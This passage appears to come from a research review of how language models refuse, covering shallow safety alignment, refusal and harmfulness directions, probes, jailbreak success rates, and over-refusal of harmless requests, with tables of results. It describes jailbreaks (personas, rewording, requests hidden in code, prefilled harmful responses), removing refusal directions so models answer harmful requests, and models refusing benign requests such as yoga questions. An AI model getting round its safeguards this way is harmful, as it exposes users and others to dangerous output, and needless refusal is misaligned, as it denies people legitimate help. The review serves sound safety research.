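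Lyu and colleagues tested how far this training generalises by placing the harmful passage later, after the response had begun as a refusal. A model trained by Qi's method produced harmful content in 18% to 34% of these cases, compared with 4% to 21% when the passage came at the start. With ordinary refusal training, both figures were above 75%, so most of the benefit carried over. But the position of the passage should have mattered less if the model had learned to stop whenever the text so far was harmful. It seems to have learned partly from where the harmful text usually appeared, which is a cue like an alarming word in a request.

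### Stronger suppression at every position

Preference training can affect later tokens without such examples. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) took three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose safety training had been removed and retrained them with DPO. Their method orders the training pairs from easy to hard. A pair counts as easy if the model's own response resembles the safe answer more than the unsafe one. Training runs in three stages, and each stage introduces its harder pairs gradually.

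For each token yₜ of an unsafe response, they measured

δ(t) = log π_before(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π_after(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the two πs are the model's probabilities before and after training. Over 200 unsafe responses, total suppression was about three times as large as with standard DPO. At positions 20 to 100, the average rose from 3.3 to 9.0, or 2.7 times.

The method increased suppression at almost every position, but the two ratios are nearly the same, so it didn't shift suppression towards the later positions. Kumar and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as deeper alignment. The figure for standard DPO is also high for a method that supposedly affects only the opening. If the logarithms are natural, an average of 3.3 means that an unsafe token well into the response became about 27 times less likely. That token's probability could have gone to a refusal, to garbled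 text or to another harmful wording, so δ(t) doesn't measure how often the model would stop.

When a response had already begun harmfully, switching from standard DPO to the curriculum reduced the failure rate from 41.6% to 29.1% for Llama 3, from 60.0% to 23.5% for Qwen3 and from 34.2% to 15.3% for Yi 1.5. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed at or near zero.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, also found effects beyond the opening of a response. Removing at most about one in 100,000 of a model's parameters sharply reduced its ability to produce harmful answers while largely preserving its general abilities. In OLMo 3 checkpoints from before preference training with DPO, the removal worked mainly by making the model refuse. From DPO onwards, it impaired harmful answers even when the model couldn't refuse. Preference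 training had apparently changed how the model produces harmful text, as well as how it starts its responses.

Training a model to reason before it answers shifts where in the response it diverges from the same model without that training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment before deciding whether to answer. Its divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains a model's safety reasoning, the divergence stayed high throughout responses to safety-related requests and low on general ones.

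### How the training method shapes refusals inside a model

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training the same base models to refuse: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning added, and ORPO, a form of preference optimisation that needs no separate reference model. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of harmful StrongREJECT requests, most of them in altered forms, that got an unsafe response. The second is the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model refused.

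| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

Both alternatives made fewer errors of each kind than ordinary fine-tuning on all three models, so they separated harmful from harmless requests better, at least on these tests. On the altered requests in WildJailbreak, the models trained with reasoning still gave unsafe responses 37% to 45% of the time, compared with 3% to 22% for the ORPO models. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the ORPO models also learned from unsafe responses and were trained on a somewhat different set of prompts.

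The researchers then looked for each model's refusal *circuit*, the set of internal parts that produce refusals. Supervised fine-tuning and ORPO gave refusal directions that were more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen models trained with either of the first two methods, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts along these directions peaked in the middle layers, while in those trained with reasoning it grew gradually through the layers.

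Depth here refers to the layers that process a single token, whereas Qi and colleagues use it for positions in a response. A refusal that draws on many layers could still be confined to the opening words. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no single method spread refusal across many parts, left general ability intact under steering, and also allowed small, targeted corrections. The details of the circuits may be less stable than the broad differences. When they ran the same Gemma model twice under matched settings, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to an answer.

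### What depth says about the concept

Two models could differ from their base versions only in the first token of a response, with one refusing harmful requests and the other refusing requests that contain an alarming word. Their KL curves could still be identical along a harmful answer to an alarmingly worded request. The curve shows where in the response training has changed the model's behaviour, whereas the target and cue hypotheses are about which requests cause the change. A model could classify a request correctly but use that classification only in its opening words, and have no learned tendency to stop if the opening goes wrong. Shallow alignment is therefore evidence that the model's classification of a request only weakly affects its output, but not by itself evidence that the model learned the wrong concept.

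One could object that a model with a concept of harm should recognise harm in its own text as well as in a user's request. If it writes hundreds of words of dangerous instructions without stopping, perhaps it never had the concept and only learned to associate certain requests with certain ways of starting a response. If so, the model should show no sign of recognising the harm late in its response, which researchers can test.

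In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models the first part of long harmful responses and checking whether the models refused within the next 50 tokens. They also tried several ways to elicit or read the model's assessment of the response at that point. One was to insert the chat-template markers that normally introduce the model's turn, which put the model back at the position where it usually decides whether to refuse. Another was to train a probe on the hidden states at those markers. The table gives the range of results across four sets of harmful requests for Gemma 2 9B, 500 tokens into the response.

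| Method | Harmful responses refused or stopped |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0% to 1.3% |
| Qi and colleagues' part-way refusal training | 47.0% to 61.3% |
| Inserting the markers for a new turn | 79.2% to 93.6% |
| Asking the model whether its response was harmful | 95.0% to 98.7%, and 99.2% on AdvBench |
| Probe at the inserted markers | 99.7% to 100% |

The original model almost never stopped on its own, but it usually gave the right verdict when asked. Inserting the markers also restored most refusals without further training. These results contradict the objection's prediction and fit the disconnection hypothesis, since the model had information available that could have supported a refusal while it continued the harmful text. In one example that Zhang and colleagues examined, internal features linked to refusal were almost inactive along the harmful text and became active at the inserted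 markers. The probe kept working up to 2,500 tokens into a response.

The results are weaker evidence that the model recognises harm itself rather than alarming words. Long harmful answers are full of such words, while most of the harmless tests, such as maths and programming, are not. XSTest is a better check because many of its harmless questions contain alarming words. On XSTest, the inserted markers stopped 6.2% of the responses and the probe stopped 0.4%. But its questions are short, so it doesn't test long harmless texts that share the vocabulary of harmful ones, such as a detailed safety manual.

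The probe could also have learned to detect one model's style, because all of its harmful training examples came from a single jailbroken GPT model, while the harmless ones came from other sources. The long harmful responses in the test came from a jailbroken GPT model as well. But style can't be the whole explanation, because when jailbreaks led Gemma to write the harmful text itself, the probe still reduced their success rate from more than 50% to 2%.

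Reasoning models can also be on course to refuse a harmful request and then answer it. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusals and tracked its score through the written reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the score stayed high during the reasoning and dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop. The researchers traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. Disabling 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. This intervention is better evidence than the probe scores alone that the models lose the refusal between reasoning and answer.

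It is still uncertain what a probe detects just before a response begins. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, studied the same position in 15 models, using requests instead of partly written responses. At the same rate of false alarms, signals there caught 44% of harmful requests, while the models' refusals caught 32%. But the signals tracked whether each model refused, even on requests that some models refused and others did not. The probe in *Any-Depth Alignment* may similarly detect that the model would refuse if it began a new turn, which need not mean that the model classifies the text as harmful.

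## Whether the internal signal for refusal tracks harm

Researchers can make a chat model refuse almost any request by changing its hidden states. Arditi and colleagues subtracted each model's mean hidden state on harmless instructions from its mean on harmful ones, then added the resulting direction at one layer. When given 100 harmless instructions, chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters refused ones that they normally answered. Gemma 7B, for example, wouldn't list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction from the hidden states made the models answer instructions that they normally refused.

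A direction that causes refusals need not represent harm. Arditi and colleagues chose this one for its effect on refusals. The subtraction gave them one candidate for each layer and each template token after the instruction, and they kept the candidate that worked best at producing and preventing refusals on a small validation set. Gemma's warning about yoga doesn't show whether the direction represents harm, because adding it may have made the model represent yoga as harmful, or may have made the model refuse and then generate a reason to match.

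### Separate signals for harm and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for a representation of harm distinct from that of refusal. They read hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat template, just before the response begins. The model has processed the whole request by both points.

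The researchers formed one cluster from harmful instructions that the model refused and another from harmless instructions that it answered, then checked which cluster its mistakes fell into. Harmful instructions that the model answered were grouped with the refused harmful ones at the last instruction token, but with the answered harmless ones at the end of the template. The disconnection hypothesis predicts this pattern, since the model seems to represent the harm but not act on it.

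Some of those mistakes may not have been real, though. Zhao and colleagues labelled behaviour at the instruction token by running the models without the usual template. Mishra and colleagues repeated that run on 18 models and found that refusals fell mainly because the replies became incoherent. The models had not really answered many of the harmful instructions that were counted as accepted.

Steering experiments give better evidence. Zhao and colleagues used the difference in means at the last instruction token as a *harmfulness direction*. Adding it to harmless instructions also made models refuse, so refusals alone can't distinguish it from the refusal direction. The researchers therefore asked the model after each instruction whether the instruction could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Models normally answered "No" for harmless instructions. Steering along the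 harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusals, because a push towards refusing would be unlikely to produce the word "Certainly". The second is harder to interpret because "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless instruction and a word that might begin a refusal, and Zhao and colleagues counted it as a refusal in this test. The refusal direction could therefore have changed the model's judgement and still produced "No".

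*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), a study of reasoning models, avoids this ambiguity by asking a model to classify requests as safe or unsafe. Steering against perceived harmfulness changed the verdict to safe. Steering away from compliance, which should work much like adding the refusal direction, made the model decline to classify the requests. So at least in these models, steering towards refusal seems to stop the model from giving a verdict rather than change the verdict.

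Mishra and colleagues tested the separation in another way, by comparing 15 models with one another. They scored each request by how much more its hidden states resembled the average harmful request than the average harmless one. For two models A and B, they took the requests that only one of them refused. Let π(A) be the probability that A's score is higher for a request A refused than for one A answered, and π(B) the same for B. Their measure is

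Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

If each model gives each request the same score as the other does, regardless of whether it refuses, Π is zero. For example, if π(A) is 0.7, π(B) must be 0.3, because A refused exactly the requests that B answered. If each model's score instead follows its own decisions, and π(A) and π(B) are both 0.7, Π is 0.4. The median Π was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the end of the template. At the latter position, the score was independent of the model's decision in the early layers and began to follow it about halfway through the network.

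This supports the claim that the two signals are separate, but the supposed harm signal can still be inaccurate. One test request asks for synonyms of "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. Llama 3 8B was right to answer it, even though its score at the instruction token wrongly marked the request as harmful, apparently because of the word "murder".

### Training the two signals to work together

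*HARC* measured the cosine similarity between the two directions across layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, it peaked around layer 12 and then fell until the directions were nearly perpendicular at layer 27. A change along one direction in the middle layers is therefore also a change along the other, but in the later layers a request can activate one without the other.

The researchers also looked for the signals during the response, using averages over its first 32 tokens. Their harmfulness direction was the mean for harmful answers minus the mean for harmless ones. Their refusal direction was the mean for refusals minus the mean for harmful answers to the same requests, so that the topic would largely cancel out. They then tested jailbreaks that gave the model a persona, reworded the request or hid it in code. With personas and rewording, both signals became strong once the harmful answer was under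 way, even where one had been weak before it began. Both stayed much weaker when the request was hidden in code.

The researchers conclude that models recognise harmful content while they are writing it. The harmfulness signal is only moderate evidence for this because, like the probe in *Any-Depth Alignment*, it may respond to harmful words. More surprisingly, the refusal signal was strong during these answers, but the models kept answering. A hidden state can therefore point along the refusal direction without the model refusing.

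HARC is also the name of a training method that tries to join the two signals. For a harmful request, it lowers

max(0, m − h) + max(0, m − r)

where h is the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the harmfulness direction, r is the same for the refusal direction, and m is a target value. If m were 0.5, a request with h = 0.6 and r = 0.1 would have a loss of 0.4, all of it from the weak refusal signal. For harmless requests, training penalises any positive value of h or r. The method applies similar losses to the response, trains the model on ordinary refusals, and discourages changes to its answers to harmless requests.

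Each cell below gives the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak, followed by the shares of harmless requests that the model refused in XSTest and in CoCoNot, another benchmark.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% / 10.9% / 7.4% | 63.2% / 9.1% / 9.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.7% / 23.9% / 27.5% | 25.7% / 33.9% / 40.9% |
| DPO | 6.7% / 48.8% / 22.1% | 32.4% / 16.5% / 15.4% |
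| HARC | 9.2% / 3.5% / 8.1% | 13.3% / 2.6% / 4.2% |
| HARC and DPO | 1.5% / 10.0% / 19.5% | 26.0% / 5.7% / 9.4% |

Both kinds of error fell with HARC, apart from a small rise on CoCoNot for Llama, as one would expect if the models already represented harm but their refusals depended only partly on that representation. Supervised fine-tuning on the same requests and refusals raised over-refusal to between 2.2 and 4.4 times its original level, so the data alone can't explain the improvement.

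The coupling may not explain the lower over-refusal. The fine-tuned models also lacked HARC's most heavily weighted penalty, the one for changing answers to harmless requests, which could reduce over-refusal on its own. The loss is also a sum of two separate terms, so a model can satisfy it by strengthening both signals on harmful requests without making refusal depend on the harmfulness signal. One could check this by steering the model along the harmfulness direction before and after training to see whether refusals follow more reliably afterwards.

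After training, requests hidden in code still succeeded 29.0% of the time for Llama, down from 35.0%, and 34.0% of the time for Qwen, down from 41.7%. None of the other three kinds succeeded more than 14% of the time. The researchers attribute this difference to the hidden states for requests in code, which had almost no component along either direction. HARC strengthens a harm signal that the model already has, and that signal was weak for these requests.

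### Eleven directions with much the same effect

So far the refusal direction has been computed from harmful requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of request that models decline. These included requests involving crime or hate speech, incomplete requests, requests that require abilities the model lacks, and requests that treat it as a human being. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. The safety-related directions were more similar to one another than to the rest.

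A typical similarity of about 0.5 could come from the method rather than from a shared component, because 10 of the 11 directions subtract the mean of the same pool of harmless prompts. If the means of two groups of declined requests and the harmless group were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The two directions from the harmless mean would then meet at 60 degrees, giving a cosine similarity of 0.5 even if the two declined groups had nothing special in common.

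Steering with these directions gave more informative results. The researchers used 200 prompts, half of which the model should refuse. Before steering, the model refused 50% of the harmful or otherwise unsuitable prompts and 50% of the harmless ones. The table shows refusals after steering along four of the directions.

| Source of the direction | Gemma 2 9B: should refuse / should answer | Llama 3 8B: should refuse / should answer | Qwen 7B: should refuse / should answer |
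|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 100% / 97% | 88% / 85% | 96% / 100% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 98% / 97% | 92% / 90% | 97% / 100% |
| Incomplete requests | 92% / 94% | 65% / 70% | 50% / 47% |

Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob, because every direction seems to trade correct refusals against over-refusals at the same rate. That description is somewhat too strong, since the direction from incomplete requests had almost no effect on Qwen, and directions have little room to differ when a model refuses nearly everything. However, they also report that both kinds of refusal rose together at weaker settings.

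The third and fourth rows matter most for the question of harm. Incomplete requests are not dangerous, yet the direction computed from them made Gemma refuse almost everything. This is the clearest evidence that a refusal direction need not represent harm. None of the directions made the models noticeably better at choosing what to refuse.

The directions did affect how the models refused. Steering with the direction from requests that treat the model as human made it stress that it wasn't human, while steering with safety-related directions made it mention danger and illegality. Gemma's warning about yoga may have the same explanation. If so, Arditi and colleagues' direction encoded something about harm as well as causing refusal.

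To find out what the directions share, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features. They found a core of features that recurred across the kinds of refusal, and others specific to particular topics or styles. Adding the ten features most associated with a given kind of refusal also raised refusals of both suitable and unsuitable prompts, while adding random features had much weaker effects. This fits an account in which the shared core makes the model decline and the other features supply the reason.

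That account concerns the moment just before the response, where Joad and colleagues read the hidden states. Mishra and colleagues found that the model's own decision is prominent there, so a harm signal separate from that decision could still exist at the last instruction token. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do, which also suggests that different judgements lead to a common way of refusing.

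### Where over-refused requests lie

If models over-refuse because harmless requests resemble harmful ones, the hidden states for the two kinds of request should lie close together. Two studies seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether they do.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, compared 100 malicious prompts, 100 ordinary ones from Alpaca and 100 from OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. They trained probes in three models to separate the malicious prompts from the ordinary ones. The probes classed most of the OR-Bench prompts as malicious. The OR-Bench prompts also had a higher cosine similarity to the malicious prompts than the ordinary prompts did.

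Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama 3.1 8B harmless tasks, such as translation, on sensitive text. At layer 12, the hidden states clustered by task, and the over-refused requests lay inside their tasks' clusters, close to requests that the model had answered. At layer 17, the direction from answered to over-refused requests had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the harm-refusal direction. The direction from answered to over-refused requests also varied between tasks. The researchers conclude that over-refusal depends on the task and has no single direction of its own.

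Both findings can be true at once. Suppose the first coordinate represents the task and the second represents how alarming the content is. Translation requests that the model answers are at (10, 0), over-refused translation requests at (10, 2), and openly harmful requests at (0, 5). An over-refused request is then 2 units from the answered ones and about 10.4 from the harmful ones, so it belongs to the translation cluster. But it is also closer to the harmful requests than the answered ones are, since those are about 11.2 units away.

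The same example shows that a modest cosine, such as 0.41, can occur even when both kinds of refusal have a common cause. The direction from answered to over-refused requests is (0, 2), because they differ only in alarming content. The direction from answered to harmful requests is (−10, 5), because harmful requests also differ from translation requests in their task. This difference in task lowers the cosine similarity between the two directions to about 0.45.

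Each study also has a weakness that the other partly avoids. Zhang and colleagues took each of their three groups of prompts from a different dataset. The OR-Bench prompts are rewrites of harmful ones, so they may resemble the malicious prompts in topic and phrasing more than Alpaca's instructions do. Maskey and colleagues controlled for this better by keeping the wording of each task the same, but they had only 48 over-refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis. They also counted any refusal of a harmless task as an over-refusal, whatever the text was about. One of their examples asks for a translation of a question about making a toxic gas. A model that refuses may be responding to harm in the text, in which case the disagreement is over what the model should refuse, not whether it relied on the wrong cue.

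In Zhang and colleagues' study, the probe probably didn't group harmless prompts with malicious ones just because the models were preparing to refuse them. In later tests, the original Mistral model refused only about 15% of the hard subset of OR-Bench. If the study's 100 prompts were no more likely to cause refusals than those in OR-Bench, Mistral would have answered most of the prompts that the probe grouped with malicious ones. In that case, the probe must have picked up something in the prompts themselves, though that could be phrasing or topic as easily as apparent harm.

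When Maskey and colleagues weakened the general harm-refusal direction, over-refusals fell from 55% to 25%, but correct refusals fell further, from 65% to 20%. A method that took the task into account was more selective. It eliminated the over-refusals and left correct refusals at 30%, which is still a large loss of safety.

Zhang and colleagues instead changed the training, giving less weight to malicious examples that resembled over-refused prompts and adding refusals that begin partway through a response, like those Qi and colleagues used. For Llama 3 8B, the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 13.7% to 8.6% and over-refusal fell from 40.3% to 25.4%. For Mistral, jailbreaks succeeded much less often, but over-refusal rose from 13.5% to 21.0%. Qwen2.5's results barely changed. The Llama result suggests that the overlap contributes to over-refusal, but it is hard to say how much because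 the training changed in two ways.

### Harm probes that fail on new data

All of these studies depend on separating harmful requests from harmless ones inside a model. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined what a probe has learned when it does this well. They trained each probe on the last layer's hidden states at the end of the prompt, using one harmful and one harmless dataset. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out examples from the same datasets but fell sharply on other datasets, as these results for Llama 3.1 8B show. The harmless training examples came from Alpaca in both rows.

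| Harmful training examples | Same datasets | New harmless requests (Dolly) | New harmful requests (HarmBench) | New harmful requests (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |

Larger models did no better. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions recognised fewer than 1% of the new harmful requests.

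The probes classed most new harmless requests correctly but called most new harmful ones harmless. This might be because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions, so a probe could score well in training by treating questions as harmful and instructions as harmless. Even the probe with 15% accuracy may have given harmful requests higher scores than harmless ones, with both below its threshold.

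Wang and colleagues then tried classifiers that only count words and short phrases. Their accuracy on familiar data ranged from 84% to 100%, and most were above 95%. Such datasets are therefore too easy to show whether a probe has found anything deeper than wording, though this doesn't prove that the probes used the same words.

The most direct test used harmless rewrites of harmful requests. GPT-4o replaced the harmful words and kept the grammar, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. If the probe responded to harm, it should classify the rewrites as harmless. GPT-4o then rephrased the rewrites while keeping their harmless meaning. The results below are for AdvBench.

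| Model | Original test data | Harmless rewrites | Rewrites after rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The Llama probe classified nearly four-fifths of the harmless rewrites as harmful, but classified almost all of them correctly when only the phrasing changed. It had evidently learned how AdvBench requests are phrased. The probes also classified between 40% and 80% of XSTest's harmless questions as harmful, so vocabulary mattered too.

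The recovery to 96.0% is limited evidence that the probe tracks harm. Every rephrased request in that test was harmless, so a probe that classified anything without AdvBench's phrasing as harmless would score close to 100%. Testing the probe on the harmful originals, rephrased in the same way, would show whether it still had any sensitivity to harm. The rewrites may also have been odd in other ways, since GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sounded or looked like the original words, and one example in the instructions changes "launder money" to "lauder clothes".

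Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn superficial patterns. Their evidence is strong for the probes they tested, but it doesn't show that the models lack a concept of harm. The harmful and harmless training sets differed in phrasing as well as in harmfulness, so a probe could use either to separate them, and phrasing was probably easier. The worked example with two axes had the same problem, where perfectly labelled data still produced a rule that depended mostly on vocabulary.

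When Wang and colleagues asked the models whether requests were safe, accuracy was between 96.5% and 100% on two harmful and two harmless datasets. They take this as a sign that the models understand harm and the probes fail to extract it. That may well be right, but word counts also do well on datasets like these. They don't report asking the models about the harmless rewrites, which would have been a better test.

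Even probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, reached 94% to 98% on familiar data. Probes on models without any instruction or safety training gave much the same results as probes on the trained ones. So a probe can separate these datasets almost perfectly without using anything the model learned from refusal training.

### What this means for the directions

The same warning applies to directions extracted from similar data. Arditi and colleagues took their harmful instructions from AdvBench and similar sets and their harmless ones from Alpaca. *HARC* used AdvBench and a collection of ordinary conversations. In both cases, the difference in means will include any differences in phrasing between the two sources. This is less of a problem for the safe and unsafe clusters in Jain and colleagues' artificial language, because the researchers controlled what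 their inputs had in common.

Steering results are less likely than probe results to mistake a dataset's phrasing for harm. Adding Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction changed a model's answer when it was asked whether an instruction could cause harm, which should not happen if the direction captured only the phrasing of AdvBench. But the model might associate that phrasing with harm, in which case a direction that captured only the phrasing could also change the answer.

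Mishra and colleagues' results suggest that the harmfulness signal at the last instruction token contains a good deal of this surface information. Zhao and colleagues had proposed using the signal as a harm detector, called Latent Guard. They reported that with Qwen2 it caught 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasion, compared with 17.8% for a dedicated safety classifier. On Mishra and colleagues' reworded requests, that safety classifier and a simple classifier based on word frequencies both beat Latent Guard in all 15 models. With 2,000 training examples of each kind, the median probability of ranking a harmful request above a harmless one was 0.75 for the word-frequency classifier and 0.65 for Latent Guard.

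A probe trained on the same examples did better, at 0.81, but a classifier that used general-purpose sentence embeddings instead of the model's hidden states reached 0.79. Mishra and colleagues also cite an experiment by Schwarz on matched pairs, in which probes scored only 0.59 to 0.69 at separating harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic, where guessing would give 0.5.

One of Mishra and colleagues' tests did find information in the hidden states that the text classifiers missed. They changed a word or two in ordinary instructions to sound violent or criminal, and set each detector to flag as many of these harmless requests as the model refused. At that setting, a probe at the last instruction token caught 47 percentage points more harmful requests than the model's refusals did, while a sentence-embedding classifier with the same training data gained only about 3 points. So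 the models seem to hold information that separates alarming words from harmful requests, and their refusals don't fully use it. But the probe also flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, while the models refused 4%. The probe had become much less sensitive to alarming words, but it flagged the form of a jailbreak as harmful.

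## Whether refusing harm and admitting ignorance use the same internal signal

Joad and colleagues compared 11 kinds of refusal, but none consisted only of questions whose answers the model doesn't know. If a model relies on the same signal to refuse harmful requests and to admit ignorance, that signal can't be specific to either, and training the model to decline one kind of request should change how it handles the other.

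### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Much of what researchers know about the triggers of "I don't know" comes from sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state x as a sum of a few features:

x ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ

Each dⱼ is a fixed direction, aⱼ is the strength of feature j, and b is a constant. Researchers train the autoencoder to reproduce hidden states while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. The few active features often correspond to something a person can recognise. Raising aⱼ is equivalent to steering along dⱼ.

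Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They looked for features that were active at the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. One feature responded to known names, and another responded to unknown names of all four types, including an invented player, Wilson Brown, and an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

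The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but their features also affected refusals in the chat model. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals and could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in larger models. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, far outside the model's normal range. Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights, a gentler test, also reduced refusals sharply.

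Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning reused a mechanism from pretraining. But the features are active at the end of the name, often before the model has processed the rest of the question. They can indicate that a name is unfamiliar, but not whether the model has learned the particular fact the user asks for.

### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, described in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a copy of the model in which interpretable features replaced some of its internal parts. They traced which features activated which others, then tested this account by changing features in the original model.

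When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it had no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features drove this response. Features that are active whenever a user addresses the assistant also activate these features, so refusal seems to be Haiku's default. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answered "Basketball". Strengthening the known-answer features during the Batkin question made Haiku name an apparently random sport.

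This default can fail when a name is familiar but the answer isn't. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Several known-name and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. It had also declined when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

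The Karpathy case fits the cue hypothesis, with familiarity as a cue for answering. It may also explain why Cheang and colleagues found that models trained to abstain still answered most of the questions about familiar people that they got wrong. A familiar name may switch off the refusal whether or not the model knows the fact.

Harm refusals in Haiku seem to start from different features than admissions of ignorance do. Some of these features respond to particular dangers, such as software backdoors. They feed into features for harmful requests in general, which lead to a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about particular harms in pretraining and that fine-tuning connects them.

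These are case studies from a method that gave researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some interventions also failed. For example, strengthening the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Michael Jordan, although a similar intervention worked in Gemma.

### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, studied two reasons to say "I don't know" other than an unfamiliar name: the model would answer wrongly, or the question has no answer. He tested five models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, on questions from SelfAware, and sorted the questions into answerable ones the model got right, answerable ones it got wrong, and unanswerable ones.

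He trained simple classifiers on two sources of information, the model's confidence (measured by the probabilities it gave to its own words) and its hidden state at the end of the question. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (*AUC*), which is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question scores higher than an unanswerable one, or a correct answer higher than a wrong one.

| Source of information | Right or wrong answer | Answerable or unanswerable question |
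|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.64 to 0.84 | 0.54 to 0.67 |
| Hidden state | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

Confidence therefore helps predict whether an answer is right but is of little use in predicting whether the question has one. The answerability signal identifies unanswerable questions but barely separates right answers from wrong ones. In Gemma 2 2B, it averaged 0.90 for questions answered correctly, 0.86 for those answered wrongly and −0.90 for unanswerable ones. A model that abstained only when this signal was low would still answer nearly all the answerable questions it gets wrong.

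The hidden-state scores of 0.97 to 0.99 overstate how well the models recognise unanswerable questions. SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources, and a classifier that only counted words scored 0.87. Wagner also used CREPE, a set of real Reddit questions, some of which rest on false premises. On CREPE, counting words scored 0.59, the hidden-state classifiers scored 0.69 to 0.73, and confidence was close to useless at 0.50 to 0.58. Classifiers trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, so some of the signal carries over between very different kinds of unanswerable question.

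When told to check a question's premises, a model challenged sound premises as well as false ones. Giving the instruction only when a hidden-state classifier flagged the question tripled the share of justified challenges. This is moderate evidence for the disconnection hypothesis, since the hidden states contained information about false premises that the model's responses didn't fully use.

At least three signals could lead a model to say "I don't know": an unfamiliar name, a low chance of being right, and a question without an answer. A comparison with harm refusals may give different results depending on which signal the researchers choose.

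### The same request with two reasons to refuse

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two kinds of refusal using 213 groups of four similar requests. In one group, each request asks how to find a phone number:

| | Should refuse | Should answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | A character in an invented novel | The Library of Congress |
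| **Safety** | A named neighbour in the user's building | The building's management office |

The researchers kept a group only if all six models refused both requests in the left column and answered both in the right one. Three were ordinary chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The other three were versions trained further, first with CRaFT to abstain on unknown facts and then with FalseReject to handle sensitive requests.

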